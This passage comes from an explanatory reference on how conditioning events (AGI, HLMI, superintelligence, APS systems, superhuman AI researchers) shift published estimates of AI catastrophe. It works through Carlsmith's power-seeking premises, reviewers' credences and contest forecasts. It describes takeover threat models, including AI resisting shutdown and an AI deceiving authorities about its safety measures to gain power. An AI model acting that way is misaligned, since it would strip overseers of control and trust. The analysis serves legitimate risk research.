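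The five derailment steps multiply to 38%, and they lower the result much less than the steps on cost, robots and mass production. An estimate for a very capable AGI at any price could leave out the latter three steps, and the remaining seven multiply to about 9%. Even that may be too low, because an expensive AGI confined to a few data centers might provoke less regulation and fewer wars than one about to replace most workers.

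Progress since 2023 bears mostly on the two software steps. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the product would rise only from 0.4% to 1.7%. If meeting the $25 limit were also certain, it would rise to about 10%. Holding the other steps fixed is reasonable only if very capable AI would not greatly speed up work on chips, robots and power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that it would do so quickly, because energy efficiency is already close to physical limits. Someone who disagrees would also need to raise the probabilities of the hardware steps.

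Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low answer. The answer can be too low if the steps leave out alternative routes, or if later probabilities aren't raised to reflect the success of earlier steps. They say they avoided both errors by keeping the steps generic and adjusting the later probabilities. For example, they assumed that a world with working AGI would build chip factories far faster than we do today.

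Their reading of the definition is more open to question. They took it to mean that AGI must be "deployed at scale" by 2043, whereas the contest required only AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do the work. They reasoned that Open Philanthropy cared about existential risk, and that a superintelligence could kill everyone in a single strike without being cheap or widely used. They concluded that a definition that mentions cost must be about the other kind of danger, from AI doing ordinary work in bulk.

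This reading means that we can infer little about the overall risk from a low probability of transformative AGI. If an expensive superintelligence destroyed humanity in 2040, the catastrophe would still count as happening without transformative AGI under their definition. In the law of total probability, a stricter definition lowers P(E) but may raise P(D|not E), because it moves dangerous futures into the group without the event. Multiplying a conditional risk by 0.4% would leave out all those futures.

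### Risk estimates that assume AGI

The Future Fund's competition and the Open Philanthropy contest are the main sources of risk estimates that assume AGI. Both organizations asked about loss of control given AGI by 2070, but they worded the outcome differently. The Future Fund wrote "humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential", while Open Philanthropy wrote "an existential catastrophe". Open Philanthropy also published the range of its judges' own answers.

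| Source | Condition | Probability of catastrophe from loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, 2022 | AGI by 2070 | 15% |
| Open Philanthropy's judges, 2023 | AGI by 2070 | About 5% to about 50% |
| 42 respondents to a survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | AGI at any date | 23.2% (mean) |
| 14 of them who called themselves experts | AGI at any date | 39.1% (mean) |

The 15% was Beckstead's own estimate, offered as fair betting odds, not necessarily the view of the whole Future Fund team. Besides the 20% for AGI by 2043, the fund published Beckstead's 60% for AGI by January 1, 2100, but no figure for 2070. Beckstead described the probability of AGI arriving in a given year as falling roughly in a straight line, with about twice as much at the start as at the end of the century. A line of that shape that adds up to 60% by 2100 gives about 20% by 2043, which matches the published number, and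 about 41% by 2070. Multiplying 15% by 41% gives an overall risk of about 6% from AGI developed by 2070, twice the 3% from using the 2043 figure.

The Future Fund's question used the word "AGI", but its condition was closer to TAI. The rules counted AGI as developed if AI systems caused a transformation as profound as fully replacing human labor would, "in economic terms or otherwise", so PASTA would probably have counted. The 15% is therefore conditional on a transformation on that scale, not on a single machine with human-level general ability. Open Philanthropy also welcomed essays about TAI or PASTA.

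Under the Future Fund's rules, causing human extinction, or drastically limiting humanity's potential, also "automatically counts" as AGI, so a less capable AI that destroyed humanity would be an AGI by definition. In the example of 100 imagined futures from the start of this reference, 12 of the 60 futures with the event ended in catastrophe, as did 2 of the 40 without it. If those 2 catastrophes also came from losing control of an AI, the Future Fund's rule would move them into the group with the event, making 14 catastrophes in 62 futures, or about 23% instead of 20%. The overall risk would still be 14%, but because all of it would now fall within the event, multiplying the conditional probability by P(E) would give the whole risk instead of a lower bound.

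Neither question set a deadline for the catastrophe. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund competition, points out that Carlsmith's model counts only catastrophes by 2070, whereas the Future Fund counted those at any time after AGI. An AGI built in 2069 would have about a year to cause a catastrophe under Carlsmith's limit and unlimited time under the Future Fund's question. This could explain some of the difference between the Future Fund's 15% and the 8% conditional figure within Carlsmith's original estimate. One reader pointed out that the Open Philanthropy question also lacked a deadline and proposed counting catastrophes up to the end of the century.

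Open Philanthropy also gave entrants some latitude in interpreting the outcome. In replies to readers, it said that entrants could focus on recognizable catastrophes such as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. It considered it debatable whether merely failing to make good use of the resources in space would be an existential catastrophe. Entrants could also write about people collectively losing control of many AGIs instead of one.

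The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* sampled online communities interested in AI risk, so its means of 23.2% and 39.1% are probably higher than other informed people's estimates. The questions did not require respondents to assume AGI by 2070, and seven respondents expected it after that. Their risk estimates did not differ significantly from those of respondents who expected AGI sooner, which suggests the 2070 deadline made little difference to estimates in this sample.

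How the essay combined the answers made far more difference. Respondents also gave a probability for each of six steps toward catastrophe, and the averages for the six multiply to 18.7%. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, because it treats the answers to each step as a range of possible values and looks at how the product varies. All six steps have to happen, so a single low value makes the product low, and more than half of the products are below 3%.

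The 1.6% is better understood as a typical result than as a probability to bet on. Someone unsure whether the risk is 1% or 50% should bet using the mean of the possibilities. Here, that mean is still 18.7% if the steps vary independently. The same answers to the same question can therefore produce estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten, which is more than most changes of conditioning event would produce.

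### Superintelligence and superhuman researchers

Some recent claims assume superintelligence, a stronger condition than AGI. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Superintelligence usually means an AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. Aguirre describes AGI as able to replace individual people, and superintelligence as able to supplant companies, nations or civilization itself.

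This condition requires much greater ability than AGI but drops the limits on cost, so a single extremely expensive system would meet it. It also specifies how the system is built, which no definition of AGI in the table does. The claim is therefore compatible with much lower estimates of catastrophe given AGI. Someone who fully accepts it could still put that probability at 15% if they think there is only a 15% chance that AGI is followed by a superintelligence built with such methods, and that nothing else would cause a catastrophe.

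AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a condition narrower than AGI, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a SAR as an AI that matches the best human AI researcher, works faster, and costs little enough for a company to run many copies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead defines SAR as arriving roughly when an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.

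An SAR need not be able to practice law, treat patients or control a robot, so the condition drops most of the breadth that AGI requires. But it compares the AI with the best people in one field rather than with a good professional. The condition also depends on what a company would choose if it had to, so SAR could arrive without anyone being dismissed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call an earlier and even narrower milestone the Automated Coder. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

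In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

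The forecast is conditional because it excludes futures in which companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, and anyone who thinks it might happen should give SAR in 2027 a lower overall probability than their forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is somewhat more skeptical even without a slowdown, putting the probability of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%.

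Lifland and colleagues also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They gave it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. TED-AI requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, which only has to beat the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks. Yet the LEAP experts' answers in the spring imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP also requires a commercial release and a majority vote, which could delay the date, but hardly by more than ten years. Most of the gap must come from different expectations about AI progress and from the months of news between the two forecasts.

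SAR affects estimates of catastrophe because many forecasters expect it to lead quickly to more general systems. Mowshowitz argues that a company with an SAR could use it to build better AIs and would soon have TED-AI or something beyond it. If so, assuming SAR is nearly the same as assuming superintelligence a little later. If chips, experiments or regulation slowed that process, many futures with SAR would go years without superintelligence, and a risk estimate that assumed only SAR should be lower than one that assumed superintelligence.

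Writers use the names of these milestones inconsistently. Mowshowitz counts an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, even if it can't do all other digital work. Someone who applied Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to a forecast based on that definition would be treating a specialist in AI research as an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Mowshowitz also lists several events that people mean when they discuss AI timelines, including AI gaining a particular capability, AI having some effect on the physical world, humans losing the ability to change course, and everyone being dead. The last two are themselves catastrophes, so a forecast of when they will happen already includes the outcome that a conditional estimate is supposed to measure.

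## APS systems

Carlsmith chose a conditioning event meant to pick out AI that could take power from people. Such an AI might be hopeless at most jobs, so the event does not require the breadth of ability that AGI and HLMI do. An AI counts as an APS system if it has all three of these properties:

- Advanced capability means that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
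- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

A thermostat isn't an APS system because it doesn't plan. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does plan, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it wrote the plan to further its own objectives. Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the AI could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. In 2021 he thought existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Whether current systems still do affects any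 estimate that treats the arrival of APS systems as a future event.

An AI that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion could be an APS system but fall far short of HLMI because it couldn't keep accounts or drive a truck. HLMI could also exist without any APS systems, if thousands of specialized programs together did every job without amounting to a planner.

Carlsmith deliberately set the capability threshold low. He wanted a condition that any dangerous AI would meet, even if many harmless systems met it too, and he doubted that any threshold separates the two groups exactly. Including the harmless systems lowers the conditional probability of catastrophe. Among more precise thresholds, he preferred one close to HLMI, but he thought AI could become dangerous before reaching it. He avoided conditioning on transformative AI because an AI that disempowered humanity would transform the world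 by doing so, which makes the transformation a result of the catastrophe he was trying to forecast.

Researchers disagree about how much the planning condition excludes. Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that any AI able to design a machine that works in the real world must already be planning in the relevant sense. If so, nearly every very capable AI would meet the condition. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view, but points out that evolution produced squirrels that store nuts for the winter without doing the other things a general planner would do. AI might likewise become very good at particular tasks without planning in a way that leads it to seek power.

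### One set of beliefs, figures from 5% to 38%

Carlsmith's six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and he estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true. The first requires only that APS systems be feasible, not that anyone builds them. He gives it 65%, a personal forecast based partly on other people's forecasts of different events. For example, Cotra's model put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. AI experts in 2017 gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the question was worded, to machines outperforming people at every task by 2066.

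The next premise is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. Carlsmith gives it 80%, because planning and awareness seem useful for many tasks. The other 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialized tools will do these tasks instead.

Carlsmith gives 40% to the alignment premise, which says that systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive enough to deploy. He expects full alignment, meaning that an AI's behavior fully matches what people intend, to be very difficult. He is less sure how hard it will be to build systems that merely behave well in the situations they actually encounter, and he expects testing to expose many of those that don't.

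After that, some deployed systems must seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%). The power-seeking must then grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone (40%), and the disempowerment must be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each row of the table shows the running product of these credences, then the probability of catastrophe given every premise down to that row.

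| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | All premises so far hold | Catastrophe, assuming all premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| Alignment is much harder than misalignment | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
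| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the credences below it. The 38% is 0.40 × 0.95. Multiplying that by the 65% for major damage gives 24.7%, multiplying by the 40% for alignment gives 9.9%, and multiplying by the 80% for incentives gives 7.9%. Multiplying by the 65% for feasibility gives the overall 5.1%. The same credences therefore put the risk at 5%, 8%, 10%, 25% or 38%, depending on which premises Carlsmith assumes are true.

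Assuming a premise is true divides the estimated probability of catastrophe by the probability assigned to that premise, so assuming a less likely premise raises the estimate more. Assuming that APS systems are feasible multiplies the estimate by about 1.5, and assuming that alignment is hard multiplies it by 2.5.

Further down the table, the conditions are less about technology and more about how badly things have already gone. The 38% estimate is conditional on AI having already done over $1 trillion of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. It is the probability that people would fail to contain a disaster already under way. An estimate conditional only on AGI starts from an earlier stage, so the two are not directly comparable.

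No row assumes only that someone builds an APS system, which is probably what most readers would take "given APS systems" to mean. If someone builds one in every future where it is feasible and the incentives are strong, and perhaps in some where the incentives are weak, the probability that one exists is between 52% and 65%, and the risk given that it exists is between 7.9% and 9.9%. If people held back in some futures despite strong incentives, the probability could be below 52%, and the conditional risk would be higher.

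These figures also leave out the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. For instance, someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity or deploy one by accident. If he added two points, all from futures in which APS systems are feasible, the risk given feasibility would rise from 7.9% to about 11%.

Carlsmith's uncertainty about his credences is as large as the effect of conditioning. His overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% when he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, and his central estimate varied from 1% to 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

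### Carlsmith's later estimates

When Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he did not publish new credences for the premises. Faster AI progress can't explain the whole increase. Even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, his other 2021 credences would give only 7.9%, or just under 10% with the two extra points. He must have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about the scenarios outside the premises.

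One possibility is that Carlsmith raised his 40% credence that $1 trillion of damage would lead to permanent disempowerment. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising it because worlds with that much damage might be more likely to end in disempowerment than he had assumed. If nothing else had changed, it would have had to rise to about 78% to bring the product of the premises' probabilities to 10%. If the 65% for feasibility stayed the same and nearly all the risk still fell within the premises, the risk given feasibility would now be above 15%.

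Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This is harder to compare with earlier estimates because it has no date or conditioning event and doesn't restrict the cause to power-seeking. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so the estimate may or may not have risen since 2022, though Carlsmith says that working through a plan for aligning superintelligence had made him more pessimistic.

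### What the reviewers assumed

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities. Nine gave one for each of the six premises: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and an anonymous reviewer. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities gives a figure that can be compared with Carlsmith's and with the other reviewers', at least if they all read the premises the same way.

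| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | All six premises | All six, assuming feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 11% | 15% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
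| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

The anonymous reviewer's overall estimate is more than four times Aschenbrenner's, but almost all of their disagreement is about when APS systems will become feasible. They nearly agree about the risk once that happens.

Reviewers can also agree on the overall risk but disagree about how dangerous APS systems would be if they were feasible. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at about 2%, but Wallace thought APS systems only 10% likely to be feasible by 2070. His next four credences multiply to a 17% chance of disempowerment if they are feasible. He gave no number for whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but unless he thought it would usually turn out well, he saw APS systems as several times more dangerous than the anonymous reviewer did.

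Assuming a premise also changes some people's estimates more than others'. Given feasibility, also assuming strong incentives and hard alignment roughly triples Carlsmith's estimate, from 7.9% to 24.7%. The same assumptions raise Thorstad's estimate 5,000-fold, from 0.00003% to 0.15%, because Thorstad gave hard alignment a probability of only 0.1%.

Some reviewers did not get their overall estimates by multiplying their answers. Kokotajlo's estimate was 65%, far above the 44% in the table. He worried that multiplying stages biases the result, so his 65% probably includes a correction, and dividing it by 77% would not give the risk from the six premises alone. Rohin Shah's estimate in the Alignment Newsletter is easier to compare with Carlsmith's 5%, since both are overall probabilities by 2070. Shah filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised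 to about 4%.

Soares used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. The premises are that APS systems become feasible, that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and that the misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%.

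Soares's 95% for alignment should be compared with Carlsmith's 35% rather than the 40% in the longer argument, because only the 40% is conditional on strong incentives. Carlsmith's two numbers imply that he gave the alignment premise about 15% in futures where APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak, because 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15% = 35%. He thought a misaligned system was less likely to look worth deploying if the incentives weren't strong.

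Assuming feasibility, the short version gives 7% for Carlsmith and 90% for Soares. But Soares had his own concept of dangerous AI in mind, roughly a system that can reason deeply enough to develop something like lethal nanotechnology, which Carlsmith called "a pretty demanding conception of AGI". Part of the gap may therefore come from conditioning on different systems rather than from disagreement about how dangerous a given system would be. The overall figures, 4.6% and 77%, are easier to compare because neither assumes that the systems arrive.

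The deadline also affects Soares's estimate. When Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares replied that the odds would be much better. His 90% therefore can't be used as an estimate that assumes only that AGI arrives at some date.

### Catastrophes outside the power-seeking route

Carlsmith counts only unintended power-seeking by AI, so his total excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power or start a war, and those in which misaligned AI does enormous harm without seeking power. He thought power-seeking was the most likely route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior, because an AI that seeks power will resist attempts to stop it. People would have a better chance of noticing and containing a malfunctioning AI that didn't resist.

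Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, treats misaligned power-seeking as one class of loss-of-control risk. Misuse is a separate pathway, and some scholars add interactions among many AI systems as another. In his review, Lifland put the risk from Carlsmith's power-seeking route at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%. By his estimates, counting only power-seeking leaves out between a seventh and a quarter of the total risk.

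*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in the Open Philanthropy contest, puts the omitted share much higher. It starts with two forecasts from the public platform Metaculus. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that at least 10% of the world's people would die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be caused by an AI failure. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. The essay divides this by 65%, its figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

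The essay then sorts these catastrophes into 16 scenarios by how fierce the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one AI or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each scenario, it gives a best guess of how much of the risk involves loss of control and how likely humanity is to recover.

| Given AGI by 2070 | Humanity never recovers | Humanity recovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
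| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Other AGI-related causes | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Total | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

On these numbers, about half of the existential risk comes from causes other than loss of control, mainly nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Power-seeking accounts for less than 5 of the 11.7 points, so an estimate that covers only power-seeking would leave out more than half of the risk.

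The 5.7% is the probability, given AGI, of a permanent catastrophe involving loss of control, although the essay's notation labels it as the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control. Of the 9.1 points for loss-of-control catastrophes in the table, 5.7 (63%) are for permanent ones. The permanent share for other causes is 36%.

Dividing by 65% is also a shortcut, because it assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 happens in a future with AGI by 2070. If the other 35% of futures had a 5% risk of catastrophe, the 26% would fall to about 23%. The split between the two kinds of cause would not change, since both would shrink in proportion.

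The split depends on the guesses about the 16 scenarios. The Metaculus questions also treated nuclear war and biological risks as separate causes from AI, so forecasters may not have counted an AI-assisted war or pandemic as an AI failure. In that case, loss of control accounts for more of the 26%, and the wars and pandemics would be added to the 26%. The essay counts a nuclear war as loss of control if a power-seeking AI helped cause it, but another forecaster could reasonably count it as a war.

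### Does multiplying many steps lower the answer?

Soares objects that Carlsmith's method tends to produce a low number whatever the subject, because people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects that the method largely accounts for it.

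Soares also thinks people raise the probabilities of later items too little, one of the errors that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid. If the first few items on someone's list have come true, the reasoning behind the list was probably sound, and the remaining items should look much more likely than they did at the outset.

Carlsmith had raised these worries himself in the report, and wrote the three-premise version partly to address them. If the answer depended only on the number of premises, with each given 50%, going from six to three would have raised it from 1.6% to 12.5%. Carlsmith's answer instead fell from 5.1% to 4.6%. It should have risen slightly, because the short version no longer requires strong incentives, but he was using round numbers. This is weak evidence in his favor, since he already had the longer argument in mind and was trying to keep the two consistent. Soares's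 own estimates did fit the objection, at 69% with six premises and 77% with three.

Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims do require several things to happen. Estimating the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires multiplying probabilities. He thinks an argument should be split into as many steps as it has, and if one factor, such as general incompetence in how society responds, drives several steps, it should become a separate premise. He thinks even the simplest version of the argument needs at least two steps, that AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and he regards three as close to the minimum. He also doubts that routes outside his premises account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking.

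Soares answers that survival may require several things too: at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. He illustrates this with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%. That figure assumes all three are necessary. Carlsmith replies that people might survive even if not all three held, for example if alignment proved easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve.

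Any such bias would affect the overall figure more than the conditional ones, because the overall figure multiplies more credences. Suppose Carlsmith's 2021 credences for incentives, alignment, damage and disempowerment were each ten percentage points too low. Correcting them would double both the overall figure, from 5.1% to 10.4%, and the figure given feasibility, from 7.9% to 16%. The figure that assumes the first four premises would rise only from 38% to 47.5%.

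## How a stricter or looser threshold moves the figure

Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5% to 38% as he assumes more of his premises, because he counts only catastrophes in which all of them are true. Estimates that assume HLMI, AGI or transformative AI are different because a catastrophe might happen before AI meets a demanding threshold. Assuming that AI meets it can therefore lower the figure as well as raise it.

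Suppose E1 and E2 are nested events and E2 is the stricter, so E2 never occurs without E1. For example, E1 could be the arrival of AI that matches a typical person at most jobs, and E2 the arrival of AI that far outperforms everyone at most jobs. Some futures with E1 go on to E2 and the rest stop short of it. The risk given E1 is a weighted average of the risks in those two groups:

P(D|E1) = P(D|E2) P(E2|E1) + P(D|E1 and not E2) P(not E2|E1)

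P(E2|E1) is the share of futures with the looser event, E1, that also contain the stricter one, E2. The formula is the law of total probability, restricted to futures with E1. The risk in its first term is conditioned on E2 alone, rather than on both events, because every future with E2 also has E1.

Forecasters seldom publish P(E2|E1), the probability of the stricter event given the looser one, but Müller and Bostrom asked for it. Their respondents assumed HLMI, defined in that survey as AI at the level of a typical person in most professions, and then estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterward. The median estimate was 10% within two years and 75% within 30. The 30-year median was 50% among highly cited AI researchers and 90% among participants in AGI conferences.

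In the same survey, Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run impact of HLMI but reported the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Their respondents' estimates implied about a one-in-four chance that superintelligence would still not exist 30 years after HLMI.

### Dilution

A looser threshold includes milder futures, which lowers the estimated risk. Suppose that half the futures that meet the looser threshold, E1, also meet the stricter one, E2. Suppose also that catastrophe occurs in 20% of the futures that reach E2 and in 2% of those that reach only E1. The risk given E1 is then 0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 2% = 11%. A forecaster with these beliefs would answer 20% if asked to assume E2 and 11% if asked to assume E1.

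The size of the drop depends on P(E2|E1). Someone who held the same views about danger but gave E2 a 90% chance, as the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey did, would put the risk given E1 at 18.2%.

Tightening the threshold far enough makes the condition almost the same thing as the catastrophe. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define two successively narrower kinds of transformative AI:

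- "Prepotent" AI transforms the world in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try.
- "Unsurvivable" AI also brings about conditions in which the human species can't survive.

If the conditioning event is the deployment of unsurvivable AI, the probability of extinction is 100% by definition. That figure is uninformative because all the uncertainty is about whether anyone will deploy such a system.

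If a catastrophe can't happen without E2, the last term of the formula is zero, and P(D|E2) is P(D|E1) divided by P(E2|E1). Tightening the condition can then only raise the figure, as it does in Carlsmith's argument. The same is almost true of Critch and Krueger's chain, but they allow for one exception. Prepotent AI might lead people to extinction along a path that they could have left at any point but never did, and such an AI would not count as unsurvivable.

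### Pre-emption

If a catastrophe can happen without E2, a stricter threshold may instead lower the estimate, because conditioning on E2 excludes futures in which catastrophe came first.

| What happens after E1 | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe strikes before E2 and prevents it | 15 | 15 |
| E2 occurs | 60 | 3 |
| E2 never occurs, and neither does a catastrophe | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

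The risk is 18% given the looser event but 5% given the stricter one, since catastrophe occurs in 3 of the 60 futures that reach E2. The 5% excludes 15 of the 18 catastrophes because they happen before E2, so someone who saw only that figure might mistake this forecaster for an optimist.

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that if transformative AI is defined by economic growth, danger could come before AI meets the definition. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design, test and mass-produce new products. Before that happens, a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. It might not need to fight anyone if it could convince the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that people calling for more were paranoid.

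Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo grants that the parallel is loose and that growth could also accelerate years before people lose control.

Thresholds that require broad ability have the same weakness. Critch and Krueger point out that AI could be unstoppable just by copying itself and consuming resources faster than people could respond, as a virus can kill its host without being more intelligent than the host. Such a catastrophe could happen long before machines could do every task that people do.

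Kokotajlo's argument concerns a "point of no return", after which people can do little to reduce the risk. The stricter event can still happen after that point. In one scenario, AI neutralizes its opposition first, and world growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year. AI has met the growth threshold, though too late to benefit people, so the catastrophe belongs in an estimate that assumes transformative AI. Suppose 10 of the 15 early catastrophes in the table were takeovers of this kind. Then 70 futures would reach E2 and 13 of them would be catastrophes, so the risk given E2 would be about 19% instead of 5%. Estimates that assume a late threshold should therefore specify whether the event still counts if it happens after people have lost control, but hardly any do.

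### When each effect dominates

Rearranging the formula gives the difference between the two figures:

P(D|E1) − P(D|E2) = P(not E2|E1) × [P(D|E1 and not E2) − P(D|E2)]

The sign depends only on the bracketed term. If the futures that stop short of E2 are safer than those that reach it, dilution dominates and the looser event has the lower figure. In the dilution example, the risk was 2% in futures that stopped short and 20% in those that reached E2. If the futures that stop short are more dangerous, pre-emption dominates and the looser event has the higher figure. In the pre-emption example, 15 of the 40 futures that stopped short ended in catastrophe (37.5%), compared with 5% of those that reached E2.

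Both effects usually operate at once. In the pre-emption example, 25 quiet futures dilute the risk given E1 from 24% to 18%. When the risk given the stricter event is fairly low, a few early catastrophes are enough to cancel the dilution. If only 2 of the 40 futures that met E1 but not the stricter event had ended in catastrophe, the risk would have been 5% given either event.

The kind of requirement a stricter threshold adds matters more than how much stricter it is. Superintelligence requires more ability than AGI, and if that extra ability is what makes AI dangerous, futures that stop at AGI should be safer. A limit on running costs, a requirement for capable robots or a vote by a panel makes the threshold harder to meet without making the AI more dangerous. Futures that fail only on those points may contain AI that can already do great harm, so a catastrophe could pre-empt the event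 by happening before the threshold is met.

The time between E1 and E2 also matters. If E2 nearly always follows within months of E1, P(not E2|E1) is close to zero, and the choice between the two events hardly affects the figure.

### The event as evidence

A conditional figure also reflects what else is true in futures where the event occurs. Suppose there are 200 equally likely futures. In 100 of them, companies and governments race to build AI with little regulation, and in the other 100 they are cautious. HLMI arrives by 2040 in 80 of the racing futures and 20 of the cautious ones. Catastrophe occurs in one in five racing futures and one in twenty cautious ones, whether or not HLMI arrives, because reckless use of weaker systems causes all the damage.

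| | Futures with HLMI | Catastrophes among them | Futures without HLMI | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Cautious | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 100 | 8 |

The risk is 17% given HLMI and 8% without it, although HLMI causes none of the catastrophes. Racing makes both HLMI and catastrophe more likely, so HLMI's arrival is evidence of a racing future. A treaty that blocked HLMI and changed nothing else would leave the risk unchanged at 25 in 200, or 12.5%.

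Statisticians write P(D|do(E)) for the probability of D if someone brings E about regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to it. In the example, P(D|E) is 17% but P(D|do(E)) is 12.5%. Nearly all published estimates of AI catastrophe that assume an event are of the P(D|E) kind. They estimate how likely catastrophe is in futures where the event happens, not how much more likely it would be if we made the event happen.

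Selection can raise or lower the figure. Weak regulation and fast progress make the arrival of advanced AI more likely, and probably make it more dangerous. But a great war could stop AI research, so futures with advanced AI are also less likely to include one, and peace probably makes AI safer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's version of AGI by 2043 requires that no war, pandemic or depression derails progress. A risk estimate conditional on their event would apply to unusually lucky futures.

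The conditioning event is also evidence about how much safety work people have done. Critch and Krueger say that humanity's chance of surviving the deployment of prepotent AI depends on which system people deploy, and therefore on how much effort they put into safety. They think an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system would most likely make the Earth unsurvivable, much as an arbitrarily chosen planet would be. Someone who accepts this could still give a low figure because they expect people to work very hard on safety before deploying such a system. Their figure would then depend as much on their forecast of human conduct as on their forecast of the technology.

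### Conditional forecasts and conditional markets
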